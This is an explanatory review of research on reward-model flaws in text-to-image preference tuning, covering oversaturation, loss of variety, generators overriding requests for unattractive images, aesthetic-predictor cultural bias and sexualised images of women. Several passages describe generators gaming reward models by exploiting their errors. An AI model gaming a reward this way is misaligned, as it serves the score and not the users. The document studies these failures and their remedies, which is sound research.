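To find out why no reward prevented this, the researchers collected 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair had the same prompt, but one was clean and the other had a malformed detail. HPS v2 scored the clean image higher in 53% of pairs, hardly better than guessing, and the LAION aesthetics predictor did so in only 42%. ImageReward did best among the existing models, at 68% when ties count as half. Grounding DINO gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, because a malformed object, such as a bent racket, is still recognisable.

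Hong and colleagues therefore added another reward. Their ArtifactReward asks an existing vision-language model whether an image contains unrealistic flaws and calculates

R = p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no))

from the probabilities of the two answers. The model itself needs no training. An automatic procedure rewrites the question several times, based on the mistakes the model makes on about 200 labelled images. ArtifactReward picked the clean image in 80% of the pairs. When the researchers added it to HPS v2, the larger generator's realism grade rose from 0.47 to 0.66 and its aesthetics grade fell from 0.65 to 0.58. They attribute the lower aesthetics grade to less exaggerated colour. GPT-4o again did the grading, so people still need to confirm that the images look better.

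### How GRPO turns small errors into large updates

The tuning method can make a reward's errors worse. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tuned FLUX.1-dev with Flow-GRPO, using HPS v2 as the reward. The score kept rising, but the images became severely oversaturated at about step 160. With UnifiedReward, a reward model based on a vision-language model, the images gradually became unnaturally dark.

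They trace the problem to the way GRPO standardises scores within a group of images. Suppose two groups of four images get these scores:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores in group A | 0.301 | 0.302 | 0.303 | 0.304 | 0.0011 |
| Scores in group B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.11 |
| Advantages in both groups | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 | |

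The score gaps in group B are 100 times larger than in group A, but dividing by the standard deviation removes that difference. If the reward model's typical error is 0.005, the ranking in group A is mostly noise, yet it changes the generator as much as the ranking in group B. Wang and colleagues call this an illusory advantage.

Random errors would largely cancel out over many groups, but a small, consistent bias would not. If the more saturated image scores just 0.001 higher each time, every group of otherwise similar images pushes the generator towards saturation as strongly as a larger difference would. HPS v2 gave images in the same group more similar scores than UnifiedReward did, and images from the generator trained on it also collapsed earlier.

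Pref-GRPO replaces the scores with win rates. A vision-language model compares every pair of images in a group, and each image's reward is the fraction of the other images it beats. In a group of eight, an image that beats five of the other seven gets 5/7, or about 0.71. GRPO then standardises the win rates as usual.

The researchers argue that this works because win rates are more spread out than scores. That can't be the full explanation, because GRPO then divides by the spread. Four images in a clear order have win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which give the same advantages as in the table, however alike the images are. Win rates do limit the influence of outliers. If one image in a group of eight exploits a flaw in the reward model and the other seven have equal scores, its advantage is 2.65. With win rates and a clear order, the top image gets only 1.53. A model that compares two similar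 images may also judge them better than one that scores each image separately.

The next table separates these effects. UniGenBench has 600 prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro checks whether the images meet specific requirements in them.

| Reward used to tune FLUX.1-dev | UniGenBench | GenEval | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.30 | 62.92 | 6.13 |
| HPS v2 | 58.77 | 59.31 | 6.20 |
| HPS v2 and CLIP | 61.81 | 64.85 | 6.25 |
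| UnifiedReward, scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 6.31 |
| UnifiedReward, scores converted to win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 | 6.35 |
| Pref-GRPO | **69.46** | **70.53** | **6.52** |

Converting the same scores to win rates added only 0.7 points on UniGenBench, and using a model that compares pairs directly added another 5.1. Most of the measured gain therefore seems to come from the pairwise model. The conversion may matter more for stability, since it alone removed much of the drift towards darkness in the sample images.

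The HPS v2 results also show why one reward model is a poor check on another. The HPS v2 version followed prompts less well than the original, and its images tended to be oversaturated. Yet its aesthetics score, PickScore and ImageReward score all rose, even though none of the three was used in training. All three probably give higher scores to vivid colours, as HPS v2 does.

Comparing every pair takes longer. For groups of eight images, calculating the rewards took 7 seconds per training step instead of 3, and for groups of 16 it took 22 seconds instead of 5. The method still worked well when the judge made some mistakes. Reversing 10% of the comparisons at random lowered the UniGenBench score only to 67.92. In the study's human check, Gemini's grading agreed with the majority of five annotators on 83% of 400 items, but this doesn't show whether people prefer Pref-GRPO's images.

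### How variety disappears

Most reward models score each image on its own, so the reward doesn't depend on whether a generator's images vary. Ten nearly identical images that each score 8 receive a higher reward than ten different ones that average 7.5. The penalty for moving away from the reference model preserves some variety, but only if it is strong enough.

The usual way to measure variety is to generate N images for one prompt from different starting noise and average the distance d over all pairs:

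D = 2 / (N(N − 1)) · Σ d(x_i, x_j)

LPIPS, a common measure of the distance between two images, compares how an image-recognition network responds to each, so it picks up differences in texture and local shape. DreamSim, introduced in 2023, was trained on people's judgements of which of two images looks more like a third, and it captures more of the layout and content than LPIPS does.

The average distance between pairs of images can hide a loss of variety. Suppose four images form two pairs of near-duplicates, with a distance of 0.1 within each pair and 0.7 between images from different pairs. The average is (2 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.7) / 6 = 0.5, although there are essentially only two different pictures. Malformed images can also be very different from each other, so a variety measure is useful only alongside a measure of quality.

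Chen and colleagues mainly measure something else, namely whether a generator still produces different images when the prompts ask for them. Their benchmark, DivGenBench, has 800 prompts for each of four features:

- *Faces:* the average similarity between generated faces, according to a face-recognition network (lower is better).
- *Style:* how much of a large collection of paintings the generated styles cover, relative to real paintings.
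- *Layout:* how little the positions of objects overlap between images made from the same prompt.
- *Tone:* how much saturation, brightness and contrast vary.

The table shows FLUX.1-dev before and after tuning on HPS v2.1 with four methods. SRPO is another method from 2025, and D²-Align is the group's own.

| Method | HPS v2.1 score | Face similarity | Style coverage | Layout variety | Tonal variety |
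|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | **0.367** | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | **0.251** | **0.253** | **0.636** | **0.412** |

The two methods with the highest reward scores lost variety on every measure. Flow-GRPO lost about three quarters of its style coverage, and its GenEval score fell from 0.663 to 0.517.

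People noticed the loss too. Twenty evaluators looked at 80 sets of images and chose the model that best showed the requested variety. For tone, they chose the original generator 26.7% of the time, DanceGRPO 10.3% and Flow-GRPO 7.7%.

### How D²-Align corrects the reward

Chen and colleagues blame the collapse on biases in the reward model, such as HPS v2.1's preference for smooth, glossy pictures. They found that adding "realistic" to the prompt before scoring lowers the score of a glossy image, which brings it closer to human judgement. Choosing such words by hand is slow, so D²-Align learns a correction to the prompt's embedding:

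1. The generator stays fixed and makes images for the training prompts.
2. For each prompt embedding e, the method calculates e₊ by adding a vector b and e₋ by subtracting it, then rescales both to length 1. The same b applies to every prompt.
3. HPS v2.1 scores each image against e₋ + 1.5(e₊ − e₋) instead of e.
4. Over 3,000 training steps, b changes so as to raise this corrected score.
5. The vector b then stays fixed, and the generator trains for 20 steps on the corrected score.

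It isn't clear why this should remove a bias, because nothing in step 4 identifies gloss or any other fault. One possible explanation is that b moves the prompt's embedding closer to the images the generator already makes. Those images would then score well from the start, so shifting towards the style that HPS v2.1 scores highest would raise the score less. Leaving out the correction did make the results worse overall, so b seems useful.

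Training length complicates the comparison. D²-Align and SRPO trained the generator for 20 steps, while DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO trained it for 300. A step isn't equivalent across these methods, but SRPO also kept most of the original variety without D²-Align's correction. Part of D²-Align's advantage may therefore come from changing the generator less.

Twenty evaluators compared the original model and the four tuned versions on 100 prompts, and chose D²-Align as the overall favourite 48.2% of the time, against 20% by chance. Its lead was clearest on detail (61.7%) and smaller on colour (29.0%). But its GenEval score of 0.636 was slightly below the original's, so it didn't fully prevent the loss in prompt following.

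### A separate target for each prompt

Some prompts can't produce high scores without reward hacking. A picture of a plain white mug may never score as well as one of a palace at sunset, however good it is. Once the generator draws the mug as well as it can, it can raise the score further only by adding needless decoration or exploiting errors in the reward.

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, argue that most methods ignore this by minimising C − R, where R is the reward and C is a constant for all prompts. This loss always pushes for a higher reward, whatever the value of C, because a constant doesn't affect the gradient. A separate target for each prompt gives training a point at which to stop.

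Before training, the PG-OT method generates 50 images per prompt, scores them with several reward models and keeps the Pareto frontier as its targets. It then uses optimal transport, a mathematical method for matching two sets of points as closely as possible overall, to assign weaker images to points on the frontier.

Suppose the frontier has two points, with scores of (0.9, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.9) on two rewards, and the generator makes two weaker images with scores of (0.4, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.4). Matching the first image with the first point and the second with the second gives a total squared distance of 0.34 + 0.34 = 0.68, while the opposite matching gives 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.00. The matching with the smaller total pairs each image with the point that scores higher on the same reward. Backpropagation then changes the generator to reduce the distances within these pairs.

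Ba and colleagues also remove unreliable rewards during training. They start with four reward models. CLIP predicted people's choices 60.3% of the time, HPS 72.9%, and two newer models, ICT and HP, 87.6% and 88.5%, although ICT and part of the test data come from the group's own earlier work. GPT-4o checks for early signs of collapse at regular intervals. If it finds them, they drop the responsible reward and return to an earlier version of the generator. GPT-4o agreed with human experts on 90.5% of 200 test cases. After the unreliable rewards are gone, newly generated images can raise the targets.

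On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, 48.0% of the tuned model's images scored higher than the original model's on both ICT and HP, compared with 36.2% for the best alternative. Only 17.1% scored higher on all four rewards, and only 43.6% matched the prompt better, as measured by CLIP score.

In a comparison on 300 prompts, ten annotators preferred PG-OT to the original generator 76.3% of the time, to training on a weighted sum of all four rewards 79.6% of the time, and to training on HP alone 61.3% of the time. These percentages all match whole numbers of wins out of 93, so each may come from fewer than 300 comparisons. PG-OT adds little computing time. Generating the targets took two hours, about 12% of total training time, and each training step took 3% longer.

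### Penalties, early stopping and search

*Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents DAV, a method that alternates between searching for good images and training the generator to imitate them. In the search stage, the generator produces several candidates for the next denoising step, and DAV favours those likely to lead to a high reward. In the training stage, the generator learns to reproduce the denoising paths that the search found.

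The aim is to preserve variety by changing the direction of the KL divergence. Suppose the search finds equal numbers of good photographs and good watercolours, but the generator makes 99% photographs. Measured from the generator's images, as in the usual tuning objective, the divergence from the search results is

0.99 log(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 log(0.01/0.5) ≈ 0.64

Measured from the search results, it is

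0.5 log(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.01) ≈ 1.61

The second version penalises neglecting watercolours much more heavily, and the penalty would grow without limit as they disappeared. DAV's training stage minimises this version, but it can only preserve what the search finds. If the search found only a narrow range of images, the generator would still produce a narrow range.

One study tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the LAION aesthetics predictor. It also tested DAV-KL, which adds a penalty for moving away from the original generator, and DAS, which searches during generation without changing the generator's weights.

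| Method | Aesthetics | LPIPS variety | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.40 | **0.65** | 0.90 |
| DDPO | 6.83 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| DRaFT | 7.22 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| DAV | **8.04** | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| DAV-KL | 6.99 | 0.58 | **1.13** |
| DAS | 7.22 | **0.65** | 1.07 |

DAV scored higher on aesthetics than DDPO and DRaFT and lost some variety, but less than they did. The penalty recovered part of the variety but lowered the aesthetics score by about one point. DAS matched DRaFT's aesthetics score with no loss of variety, so it may be the better choice when a user can wait longer for each image. These results come from automatic scores on an old generator.

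Early stopping can prevent the worst damage, but it doesn't fully preserve variety. The DDPO and DRaFT figures come from the last versions saved before over-optimisation set in, and both models had already lost more than a quarter of their original variety, as measured by LPIPS. A developer therefore has to check variety separately and may need to stop well before the images look bad.

A stronger penalty has a similar drawback, since it reduces useful changes along with harmful ones. The right strength also seems to depend on the reward. Chen and colleagues trained with HPS v2.1 using Flow-GRPO, which relies on such a penalty, and kept settings that had been stable for PickScore. Flow-GRPO lost more variety than any other method they compared. Developers should therefore retune the penalty's strength whenever they change the reward.

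Combining rewards helps when their errors differ. Adding CLIP to HPS v2.1 raised Flow-GRPO's style coverage from 0.044 to 0.133 and its tonal variety from 0.168 to 0.316, but both stayed below the original generator's. In the Pref-GRPO experiments, the same kind of combination reduced oversaturation but did not eliminate it. Neither combination helps with faults that both rewards miss, such as malformed hands.

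The remedies differ considerably in what they cost and in who judged the tuned images.

| Remedy | Main cost | Who judged the images |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger penalty | smaller gains, repeated tuning of its strength | automatic scorers |
| Early stopping | smaller gains, regular checks during training | automatic scorers |
| Combined rewards | more scorers to run, weights to choose | mostly automatic scorers; people preferred PG-OT to a weighted sum |
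| ArtifactReward | about 200 labelled images, lower aesthetics grades | GPT-4o and other models |
| Pairwise win rates | more than twice the time for calculating rewards | Gemini 2.5 Pro and reward models |
| D²-Align | 3,000 steps to learn the correction | 20 people in each of two studies |
| PG-OT | 50 images per prompt before training | ten people |
| Search-based training (DAV) | many extra candidates during training | automatic scorers |

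D²-Align and PG-OT have the best evidence because people judged their images, but only D²-Align's evaluators judged variety directly. Ba and colleagues compared PG-OT with the best saved version of each rival, and the one trained on HP alone came closest to PG-OT when people judged the images. This suggests trying a better reward model before the more complicated method, since a developer with an accurate one may get much of the benefit by stopping training at the right time.

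## How aesthetic tuning overrides what users ask for

Even a reward model that measured average taste perfectly would cause problems, because users sometimes want a picture that most people would find unattractive. A photographer may ask for heavy motion blur, or a charity may ask for a bleak, badly lit street. A generator tuned to please the average viewer may return a sharp or sunny picture instead.

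In *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) accept that an average preference exists as a statistic, but object to applying it when a user has explicitly asked for something else. The average describes an imaginary viewer who may have little in common with the person typing the prompt. Their argument covers deliberate flaws and dark moods, but not accidental errors or truly unsafe images. They don't consider an anti-war picture unsafe merely for showing the horrors of war.

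### Requests for unattractive images

An earlier version of the paper, *Aesthetic Alignment Risks Assimilation* (2025), already contained the main experiment:

1. The researchers drew 300 captions of everyday scenes from COCO.
2. For each caption, they picked two to four visual traits at random from a list of 12, such as clarity, brightness, lighting and emotion. The list comes from VisionReward, a reward model whose labelling guide describes what a bad rating means for each trait.
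3. Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, rewrote the caption to ask for those bad traits. A caption about a cat might become a request for a blurred, noisy and distorted cat.
4. Ten generators from four families each made one image from the plain caption and one from the rewritten prompt.
5. Qwen3-VL decided which of the two images fitted the rewritten prompt better, or declared a tie.
6. Reward models scored both images against the rewritten prompt.

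A scorer is correct if it gives the higher score to the image that Qwen3-VL chose. The researchers dropped ties. They also tested CLIP and BLIP, two image-text matching models not trained on preferences.

| Scorer | Whose preferences it learned | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP | nobody's | 96.5% |
| CLIP | nobody's | 91.3% |
| PickScore | web users judging images for their own prompts | 85.1% |
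| HPS | Discord users judging images for their own prompts | 83.5% |
| ImageReward | hired annotators | 76.2% |
| MPS | hired annotators | 70.6% |
| HPS v2.1 | hired annotators | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | screened annotators, plus older datasets | 38.1% |

HPSv3 did worse than guessing, so it usually gave the higher score to the image that ignored the request. Guo and colleagues argue that the prompts can't have been too complicated, since the much simpler CLIP and BLIP did well. CLIP's result doesn't prove this, because a scorer that always chose the image from the rewritten prompt would have done about as well without understanding anything. The published accuracy and F1 scores (F1 is another measure of correct classification) imply that this image was the right answer in roughly 90% of the untied pairs. BLIP's F1 score also doesn't quite fit its accuracy, so one of the two figures may be wrong.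 Neither problem explains why HPSv3 preferred the conventional picture in most pairs.

The two reward models trained on people's judgments of images made from their own prompts did best. Someone who asked for a murky picture is likely to choose the murky one, whereas a hired annotator who didn't write the prompt may choose the cleaner one, particularly if the instructions prioritized looks, as HPD v2's did. The reward models also differ in design and other training data, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of who judged the images.

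Qwen3-VL both wrote the prompts and supplied the reference answers, so it may have favoured images that matched its own wording. To check its answers, 18 people judged 40 cases, ten each. Their weighted kappa with Qwen3-VL was 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They agreed with it 92% of the time excluding ties, and 85% counting ties as failures. With 40 cases, the 85% has a margin of error of about 11 points. The researchers removed images that might upset people, so the check provides little evidence about the darkest prompts. Still, errors of this size couldn't account for HPSv3's score.

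Dropping the ties is reasonable for testing scorers, because a tied pair has no right answer. But the percentages then cover only pairs of images that the generator made visibly different.

### What the generators produced

Guo and colleagues scored both of each generator's images with HPSv3 against the plain caption to measure how far the generator moved away from conventional beauty. HPSv3's bias is useful here because a large fall in the score suggests that the generator made the picture as unattractive as the user wanted. The last column gives BLIP's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how well the second image matched the rewritten prompt.

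| Generator | Main tuning target | HPSv3, ordinary image | HPSv3, requested "ugly" image | BLIP match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | not public, probably aesthetics | 12.2 | 9.1 | 0.893 |
| DanceFlux | HPS v2.1 and CLIP | 13.9 | 12.8 | 0.813 |
| PrefFlux | prompt following | 13.0 | 10.2 | 0.917 |
| FLUX.1 Krea | Krea's own taste | 12.1 | 7.7 | 0.950 |
| SDXL | none (base model) | 8.5 | 4.4 | 0.915 |
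| Playground 2.5 | aesthetics | 11.3 | 7.1 | 0.912 |
| SD3.5 Medium | none (base model) | 11.7 | 6.5 | 0.938 |
| SD3.5M-GenEval | prompt following | 11.5 | 6.6 | 0.958 |
| SD3.5M-PickScore | PickScore | 13.5 | 10.7 | 0.942 |
| Nano Banana (Google) | not public | 12.1 | 2.7 | 0.957 |

DanceFlux is FLUX.1-dev further tuned with DanceGRPO. Its score fell by only 1.1 points when the prompt asked for an unattractive image, and its "ugly" images scored higher than most other generators' ordinary ones. In about 64% of cases, Qwen3-VL judged that the "ugly" image matched the request no better than the ordinary image did.

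The results for the other two aesthetically tuned generators are less clear. Playground's score fell by slightly more than SDXL's, but from a higher starting point, so its images still looked more polished. Playground also met the request significantly less often. SD3.5M-PickScore's images also looked much more polished than the base model's, yet its success rate didn't fall significantly (p = 0.57). One reason may be that even a slight advantage over the ordinary image counts as success. A user who asks for heavy blur and gets a little would probably still be annoyed, so the success rate may understate the problem. But PickScore tuning left the match with the prompt essentially unchanged as measured by BLIP, and the study didn't have people compare the generators' images.

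### Sad faces, rough photographs and real paintings

The rewritten prompts combine several flaws, which few users would ask for at once. Guo and colleagues therefore ran a more controlled test that changed only the emotion. They used Nano Banana to generate happy faces and then edit each one to look sad, angry or afraid. They gave a reward model the happy face, an edited version and a prompt for the negative emotion.

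| Scorer | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 96% | 79% | 95% |
| HPS v2 | 70% | 64% | 88% |
| ImageReward | 55% | 49% | 77% |
| HPSv3 | 19% | 32% | 44% |

When the prompt asked for an angry face, HPSv3 scored the happy face higher 81% of the time. This is probably the group's best evidence about reward models, because the two images were meant to be otherwise identical and the right answer didn't depend on Qwen3-VL.

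The researchers also put four emotions into 30 otherwise neutral prompts and had BLIP score the generated faces. DanceFlux scored 0.61 for happiness but only 0.27 for anger, 0.33 for fear and 0.36 for sadness. FLUX.1-dev scored between 0.48 and 0.51 on all four, so DanceFlux became better at happy faces and worse at the rest. Nano Banana, however, scored higher on every negative emotion than on happiness. The researchers acknowledge that a 2024 study by Mehta and Buntain found the opposite bias, a tendency to produce negative content.

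Aesthetic tuning can also override a milder request when the subject is political. On their conference poster, Guo and colleagues compare DanceFlux with FLUX.1 Krea on prompts about war, pollution, censorship and inequality. In their view, DanceFlux turned the criticism into something polished, while Krea kept it. HPSv3 scored DanceFlux's image higher in all 20 pairs reported on the poster.

To test photographs, the group collected 2,928 with deliberate blur, grain, odd exposure or similar effects. A language model wrote two captions for each photograph, one that included its style and one that left it out, and Z-Image Turbo made a clean picture from the caption without the style. HPSv3 then scored both pictures against the caption that included the style. It rated the clean picture 5.90 points higher on average, on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 15. The gap was 13.2 points for photographs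 that imitated damaged or old film. Some of the gap may come from resolution or composition, because the two pictures differ in more than style.

About 10,000 real paintings averaged 5.86 on HPSv3, which would rank them tenth of 12 on its August 2025 leaderboard, below most modern generators. The comparison isn't fair, because the leaderboard's images came from different prompts. Henri Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* scored 1.73 even though the prompt asked for Fauvism, the style it helped to found. To rule out misunderstanding as the cause of the low scores, the researchers showed that BLIP matched the paintings with their captions almost perfectly (0.996, compared with 0.086 for shuffled captions). This confirms that the captions were accurate, but not that HPSv3 recognised what the paintings showed.

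### Is preference tuning at fault, or its target?

The two tuned versions of SD3.5 Medium offer the best comparison because both were trained with Flow-GRPO, one with a reward for prompt following and the other with a reward for a high PickScore. When asked for unattractive images, the first model's images scored 6.6 on HPSv3, almost the same as the base model's 6.5, while the second's scored 10.7. So whether reinforcement learning makes a generator ignore such requests depends largely on the reward.

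FLUX.1 Krea was tuned on preferences reflecting one company's taste, yet it followed the requests better than any other FLUX version. This could be because the company wanted to avoid the usual AI look. But FLUX.1 Krea also started from a raw model, whereas DanceFlux started from FLUX.1-dev, which probably already had some aesthetic tuning. Guo and colleagues also suggest that FLUX.1 Krea's tuning was lighter. Without results for the raw model, we can't tell whether this tuning preserved the model's flexibility or merely reduced it less.

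Adding a reward for prompt following doesn't always prevent aesthetic tuning from overriding the prompt. DanceFlux was trained on both CLIP and HPS v2.1, and CLIP identified the right image in 91.3% of pairs, but HPS v2.1 apparently had a stronger influence on the model. Developers therefore need to check how the two rewards affect the model when they conflict.

### Whose taste the LAION predictor measures

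The LAION aesthetics predictor is used both to filter training images and to reward models during tuning, which shows how a particular group's taste can become a general target.

In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) audited the predictor on three collections, focusing on images that scored at least 6.5, a common threshold for high quality. The first collection was LAION's own set of about 1.2 billion web images that had scored 4.5 or more. The researchers compared how often words for different groups of people appeared in the captions of images above and below the threshold. Images whose captions mentioned women were more likely than chance to pass, while those whose captions mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely. Among the captions of images that passed, 15,706 contained words for women and 102 contained "gay".

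The second collection was 249,351 images of works in the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 of them reached 6.5.

| Museum department | Images | Median score | Scored 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 35 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 60 |
| The American Wing | 12,292 | 4.86 | 49 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 1 |
| Arts of Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 |
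| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 0 |

Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor favours Western and Japanese art. Two Japanese printmakers, Hokusai and Hiroshige, made 55 of the 177 top images. But the museum's departments also hold different kinds of work. European sculpture has almost the same median score as the art of Africa, the Americas and Oceania, and Greek and Roman art has the lowest of all. Much of the gap may therefore arise because the predictor scores flat pictures higher than photographs of objects, which the researchers recognise as a partial explanation. Filtering images with this predictor would still be harmful, because it would remove nearly everything from cultures whose best-known works are masks, textiles or carvings.

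The third collection, WikiArt, avoids some of this problem because it consists of 81,444 pieces of visual art, mostly by Western artists working between the mid-1800s and the mid-1900s. Cityscapes, landscapes and portraits make up 39% of the collection but 73% of the images that scored 6.5 or more. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings scored that high. Of the 384 pictures by Édouard Cortès and Antoine Blanchard, who both painted French street scenes, 376 did, compared with one of Picasso's 762. The two street painters probably account for most of the 539 high-scoring cityscapes, so the predictor's bias toward cityscapes in general may be weaker than the totals suggest.

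To explain these preferences, the researchers traced the predictor's history through its code, datasets and announcement, and through an unlisted video in which Schuhmann describes building it. About 60% of the training images are contest photographs from dpchallenge.com, an English-language site, and date from 2002 to 2012. A group of 294 enthusiasts rated the AI-generated images, and the 50 most active gave 87.4% of the ratings. Only 18 volunteers rated the logos. Schuhmann gave the three datasets equal weight because the results suited his own taste.

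The contest scores also meant something different from the scores in the other two sets. Voters on dpchallenge.com compared photographs on one theme, such as skylines or fear, and contests with negative themes tended to get lower marks. A voter might give a frightening photograph a 5 because other frightening photographs were better, but the predictor is trained to treat that 5 as a score among all images. It is also trained only on average scores, which hide how much voters tended to disagree about unconventional photographs.

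This history fits the audit's results well, but Taylor and colleagues didn't retrain the predictor on other data to confirm the cause. They also go too far in attributing the predictor's design to one man's taste, since the average contest photograph had 210 ratings. Their suggestion that it mainly measures photorealism is too simple, because Baidu found that it overrates anime, and Black and colleagues, who introduced DDPO in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), noted that the predictor's highest-rated training images were mostly artworks.

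### The case for a pleasing default

Developers can reply that most people want attractive pictures, and that blur and muddy colours are usually mistakes. A generator that produced dull images unless asked for beauty would serve most users badly. Guo and colleagues answer that, of their 12 traits, only low clarity could count as a technical flaw, and that photographers use even this on purpose to convey movement or emotion. They also argue that developers shouldn't sacrifice users with unusual needs to please the majority.

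The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a default applies when the prompt leaves something open, while the experiments used prompts that said what the user wanted. A generator could give "a cat on a sofa" warm light by default and still draw a dark, blurred cat on request. Nano Banana comes close to doing both, with an HPSv3 score of 12.1 for ordinary captions and 2.7 for the rewritten ones. The case for a pleasing default therefore doesn't justify overriding an explicit request, except where safety is involved.

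Li (2026) raises a more ambitious objection, about the future of art, in *We Built a Salon, We Called It Alignment*. Li compares preference tuning to the Paris Salon of the 1860s, the official exhibition that favoured academic painting. A reward model trained on that period's taste would have given a low score to Manet's *Olympia*, which later generations admired. Li concludes that new artistic movements need work that current taste rejects, and that no improvement to the reward can supply it. The history is selective, because most rejected paintings never became famous, so a low score is hardly a sign of future greatness. Li's remedy, that people should set constraints for the generator to work within, is more persuasive than the analogy, but it requires a generator that obeys them.

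### Personal and adjustable preferences

One remedy is to fit the reward to each user instead of the average viewer. *Personalize at Test Time* combines several existing reward scores, using weights learned from each user's choices between images. Suppose a polished image scores 1.0 on aesthetics and −0.5 on prompt following, and a faithful but gloomy one scores −0.5 and 1.0. For a user whose weights are 0.8 on aesthetics and 0.2 on prompt following, the polished image totals 0.7 and the gloomy one −0.2. Swapping the weights swaps the totals. In tests with invented users and real ones from Pick-a-Pic, the fitted weights predicted choices better than the best single score did. But if every available score is higher for glossier images, no mixture with positive weights can represent someone who dislikes gloss.

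*Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026) instead trains a reward model, PAMELA, to predict individual ratings. PAMELA correctly predicted which of two images a given user preferred in 66.3% of cases, compared with 64.3% for HPSv3, and the rank correlation with each user's ratings rose from 0.40 to 0.45. These gains are small, given that HPSv3 has no information about the user. *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) avoids separate training for each user. Its model, PIGReward, uses a few of a person's past choices to describe in words the criteria that seem to matter to that person, then judges new images by those criteria.

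However, a person's past choices show their usual taste, which may differ from what they want today. Someone who normally likes bright landscapes may need a bleak picture for a funeral notice. A personal reward model could override that request just as a model of average taste does, unless it gives enough weight to the prompt.

Adjustable controls deal with this more directly. Guo and colleagues call for a setting that lets users choose how strongly general preferences affect an image, and they point to AttriCtrl, a method for adjusting individual visual attributes. Scaling down a LoRA adapter is a simple but crude way to do this, since weakening it enough to allow gloomy images might also bring back malformed hands. Separate controls would be better. Taylor and colleagues similarly recommend replacing the single aesthetics score with measures of specific properties, such as photorealism,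 but they doubt that companies will want this, because it's harder to advertise a model as the best when its scores only describe its style.

Developers can also make the score depend more on the prompt. SRPO, the method in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (2025), scores an image with two versions of the prompt and rewards the difference, which cancels any bonus for gloss that is the same under both. Suppose a glossy image scores 8 when the prompt includes "gloomy" and 9 when it includes "cheerful", while a dark image scores 6 and 4. Ordinary scoring for "gloomy" ranks the glossy image higher, by 8 to 6. SRPO subtracts the "cheerful" score from the "gloomy" score, which gives −1 for the glossy image and 2 for the dark one, so the dark image ranks higher.

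This can't work with predictors that never receive the prompt, such as LAION's. For these, SRPO compares the score of a clean image with that of a slightly noisy copy, which reduced reward hacking in the sample images. But the score still doesn't reflect whether the user asked for noise. A developer could keep such a predictor by first using a model like BLIP to discard images that don't match the prompt, then comparing only the rest on aesthetics. BLIP's mistakes would then matter more, and it failed to pick the frightened face in about a fifth of the pairs.

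## Bias in how tuned models depict people

The prompt "a photo of a doctor" doesn't specify the doctor's race, gender, age or looks, so the generator fills them in. The score a reward model gives a picture of a person depends partly on who that person appears to be, so tuning a generator to raise the score can change the person as well as the lighting and detail. Most research on this problem relies on automatic classifiers, so "White" or "female" below usually means that a classifier labeled the generated person that way.

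### Sexualised images of women

In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid and colleagues tested what happens to a picture of a person when a program raises its reward score. They used ReNO, which changes the starting noise instead of the generator's weights. Their 504 prompts asked for full-body photos of people, combining two genders, six racial or ethnic groups and 35 ordinary activities, such as eating a pizza or riding a bike. Some prompts left out some of these details. ReNO ran for 100 rounds on each of three one-step generators.

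A classifier graded every image before and after the search as neutral or as having a low, medium or high level of sexual or otherwise unsuitable content. Any image graded above neutral counted as flagged. PickScore had the largest effect, raising the share of flagged images by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 points for male ones. Bare skin as a share of the visible person also rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men. The worst combination was PickScore with PixArt-α, an open generator, where the flagged share rose by 25 points. ImageReward and the LAION aesthetics predictor produced a similar gap between women and men on one of the three generators.

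The threshold was low, so the 19 points may include a lot of mildly revealing clothing. The researchers acknowledge that the classifier may also flag women's bodies more readily than men's. But the skin measure, which only counts pixels, gives a similar result, and the sample images include undressing, sexualised poses and nudity, none of which was in the prompts.

The likely source is the sexual material in Pick-a-Pic, which *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (2025) traces to prompts written by the public. Someone who asks for a sexual picture will probably choose the more sexual of two results, and PickScore is trained on those choices. Pick-a-Pic can't be the only cause, because the LAION predictor was trained on other data and still showed the gap on one generator.

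It is also unclear how much of the effect would remain if a developer tuned the generator's weights instead of the noise. ReNO adjusts the noise for each image separately to raise its score, so it may push images further towards a high score than ordinary tuning. In the VisionPrefer test, which tuned the weights, tuning with PickScore produced only slightly more flagged images than tuning with HPS v2, although the prompts were deliberately unsafe.

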